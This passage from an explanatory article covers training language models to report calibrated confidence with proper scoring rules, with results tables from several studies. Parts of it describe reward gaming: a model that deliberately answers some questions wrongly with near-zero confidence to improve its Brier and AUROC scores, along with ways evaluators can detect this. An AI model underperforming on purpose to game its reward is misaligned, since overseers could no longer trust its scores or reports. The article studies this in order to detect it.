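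To fix this, they widen the range of confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own grade (1 or 0). If 60% were right, a right answer gets a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for each target, and learns the reasoning only from right answers. Starting reinforcement learning from this model improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers under all five methods they tried.

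Finlay and colleagues train a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. They train the first statement on the share of sampled attempts that succeed, and the second on whether that particular answer is right. They keep a separate reward for accuracy because the model might otherwise make deliberate errors.

### Forecasting events the model can't choose

These problems don't arise when the model forecasts events in the outside world. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes/no questions about news events, such as whether US inflation would reach 4% in a given month. They gave it only news from before a cut-off date. The model couldn't affect the outcome, so a proper score worked as the entire reward.

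The researchers compared five proper scores, keeping the data and training settings the same. Three were the log score, the Brier score and the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the outcome by a measure of how concentrated the forecast is. The other two came from the beta family, whose scores give extra weight to errors in a chosen part of the probability scale. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities and Beta(8,8) emphasises the middle. The outcome was "Yes" for 28.5% of the 965 test questions, so UNC is 0.204.

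| Training score | Brier score | Skill | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.09 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.19 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.19 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.18 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.18 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.15 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five scores have the same ideal forecast, but they reward progress towards it differently. If an event happens, raising the model's forecast from 1% to 10% would have improved the log score by 2.30 and the Brier score by 0.17. Raising it from 50% to 59% would have improved them by 0.17 and 0.08. Training on the log score therefore puts much more weight on avoiding extreme mistakes, which affects the forecasts the model gives when training stops after 200 steps.

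The differences in AUROC are not robust. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each, the average AUROC was 0.7395 for both. The average ECE was still lower with the log score, at 0.043 against 0.066, although the results of individual runs overlapped.

The contrast was clearer in a statistical model that splits the variation in the forecasts into information, which tracks the outcomes, and noise, which doesn't. Brier training produced more information, and log training produced less noise and less overall bias. The estimated probability of each difference was above 99.9%.

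This could matter to someone who can average several forecasts, because averaging removes noise but can't add information. In the main runs, taking the median of five forecasts raised the Brier-trained model's AUROC to 0.771 and the log-trained model's to 0.752. Some of the difference may come from longer reasoning rather than the score, because the Brier-trained model wrote more than twice as much text per forecast as the log-trained model.

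### Testing a model on the score that trained it

Training on the Brier score doesn't make a good Brier score meaningless. If a model keeps its accuracy on new questions and its confidence beats the base rate, the confidence is useful, however the model learned to state it. But the training may have taught it how often it is right on one kind of question. Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA-trained model on other sets as well:

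| Test set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA with missing evidence, as in training | 44.4% | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.17 | −1.14 |
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.24 | −1.26 |

The model trained with the combined reward ranked its answers equally well on TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA, but its confidence percentages were useful only on TriviaQA. If nearly all the calibration gaps go in the same direction, its average confidence was about 61% on CommonsenseQA and 46% on SimpleQA, which is a much smaller difference than the one in accuracy. The correctness-trained model had a better Brier score on CommonsenseQA, 0.09, but only because near-certainty suits a test on which it was right 91% of the time. On SimpleQA, the correctness-trained model scored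 0.88, so the combined reward was a large improvement there.

Deliberate errors are harder to see in these scores, because they improve nearly all of them. Take Model E from the earlier example, which gets 90% of capital cities and 30% of birth years right and states exactly those percentages. Suppose training teaches it to answer every birth-year question wrongly with 0% confidence:

| | Trying on every question | Failing on purpose on birth years |
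|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 45% |
| Brier score | 0.150 | 0.045 |
| Pooled skill | 0.375 | 0.82 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Average reward, k = 1 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Average reward, k = 2 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Only accuracy and the k = 1 reward show that the model got worse. Evaluators should repeat the questions it answered with a confidence near zero, this time asking only for a best guess, not a confidence. If accuracy rises well above the confidence originally stated, the model was withholding correct answers. A model that has thoroughly learned to fail may keep failing, so evaluators also need the comparison with a correctness-trained version.

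Checking something the reward didn't measure is more informative than computing another Brier score on similar questions. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. If only one answer can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA. They were often higher on unfamiliar question sets, but still closer to 100% than those of the model trained for correctness.

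Good stated confidence doesn't show that the model has privileged knowledge of itself either. The separate classifier in the HotpotQA experiment read only the question and the other model's response, and got a Brier score of 0.22, almost as good as the 0.21 from the combined reward. But on average over the six unfamiliar sets, the classifier did worse, scoring 0.27 against 0.21 for the combined reward.

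Training also ties a model's confidence to a particular grader. Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA answers by exact match. In one example, the question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French". The model answers "French" with 40% confidence, which is wrong under exact match. A model trained on thousands of such grades can learn to lower its confidence when its wording might not match, and it would then appear well calibrated on a test that uses the same grader.
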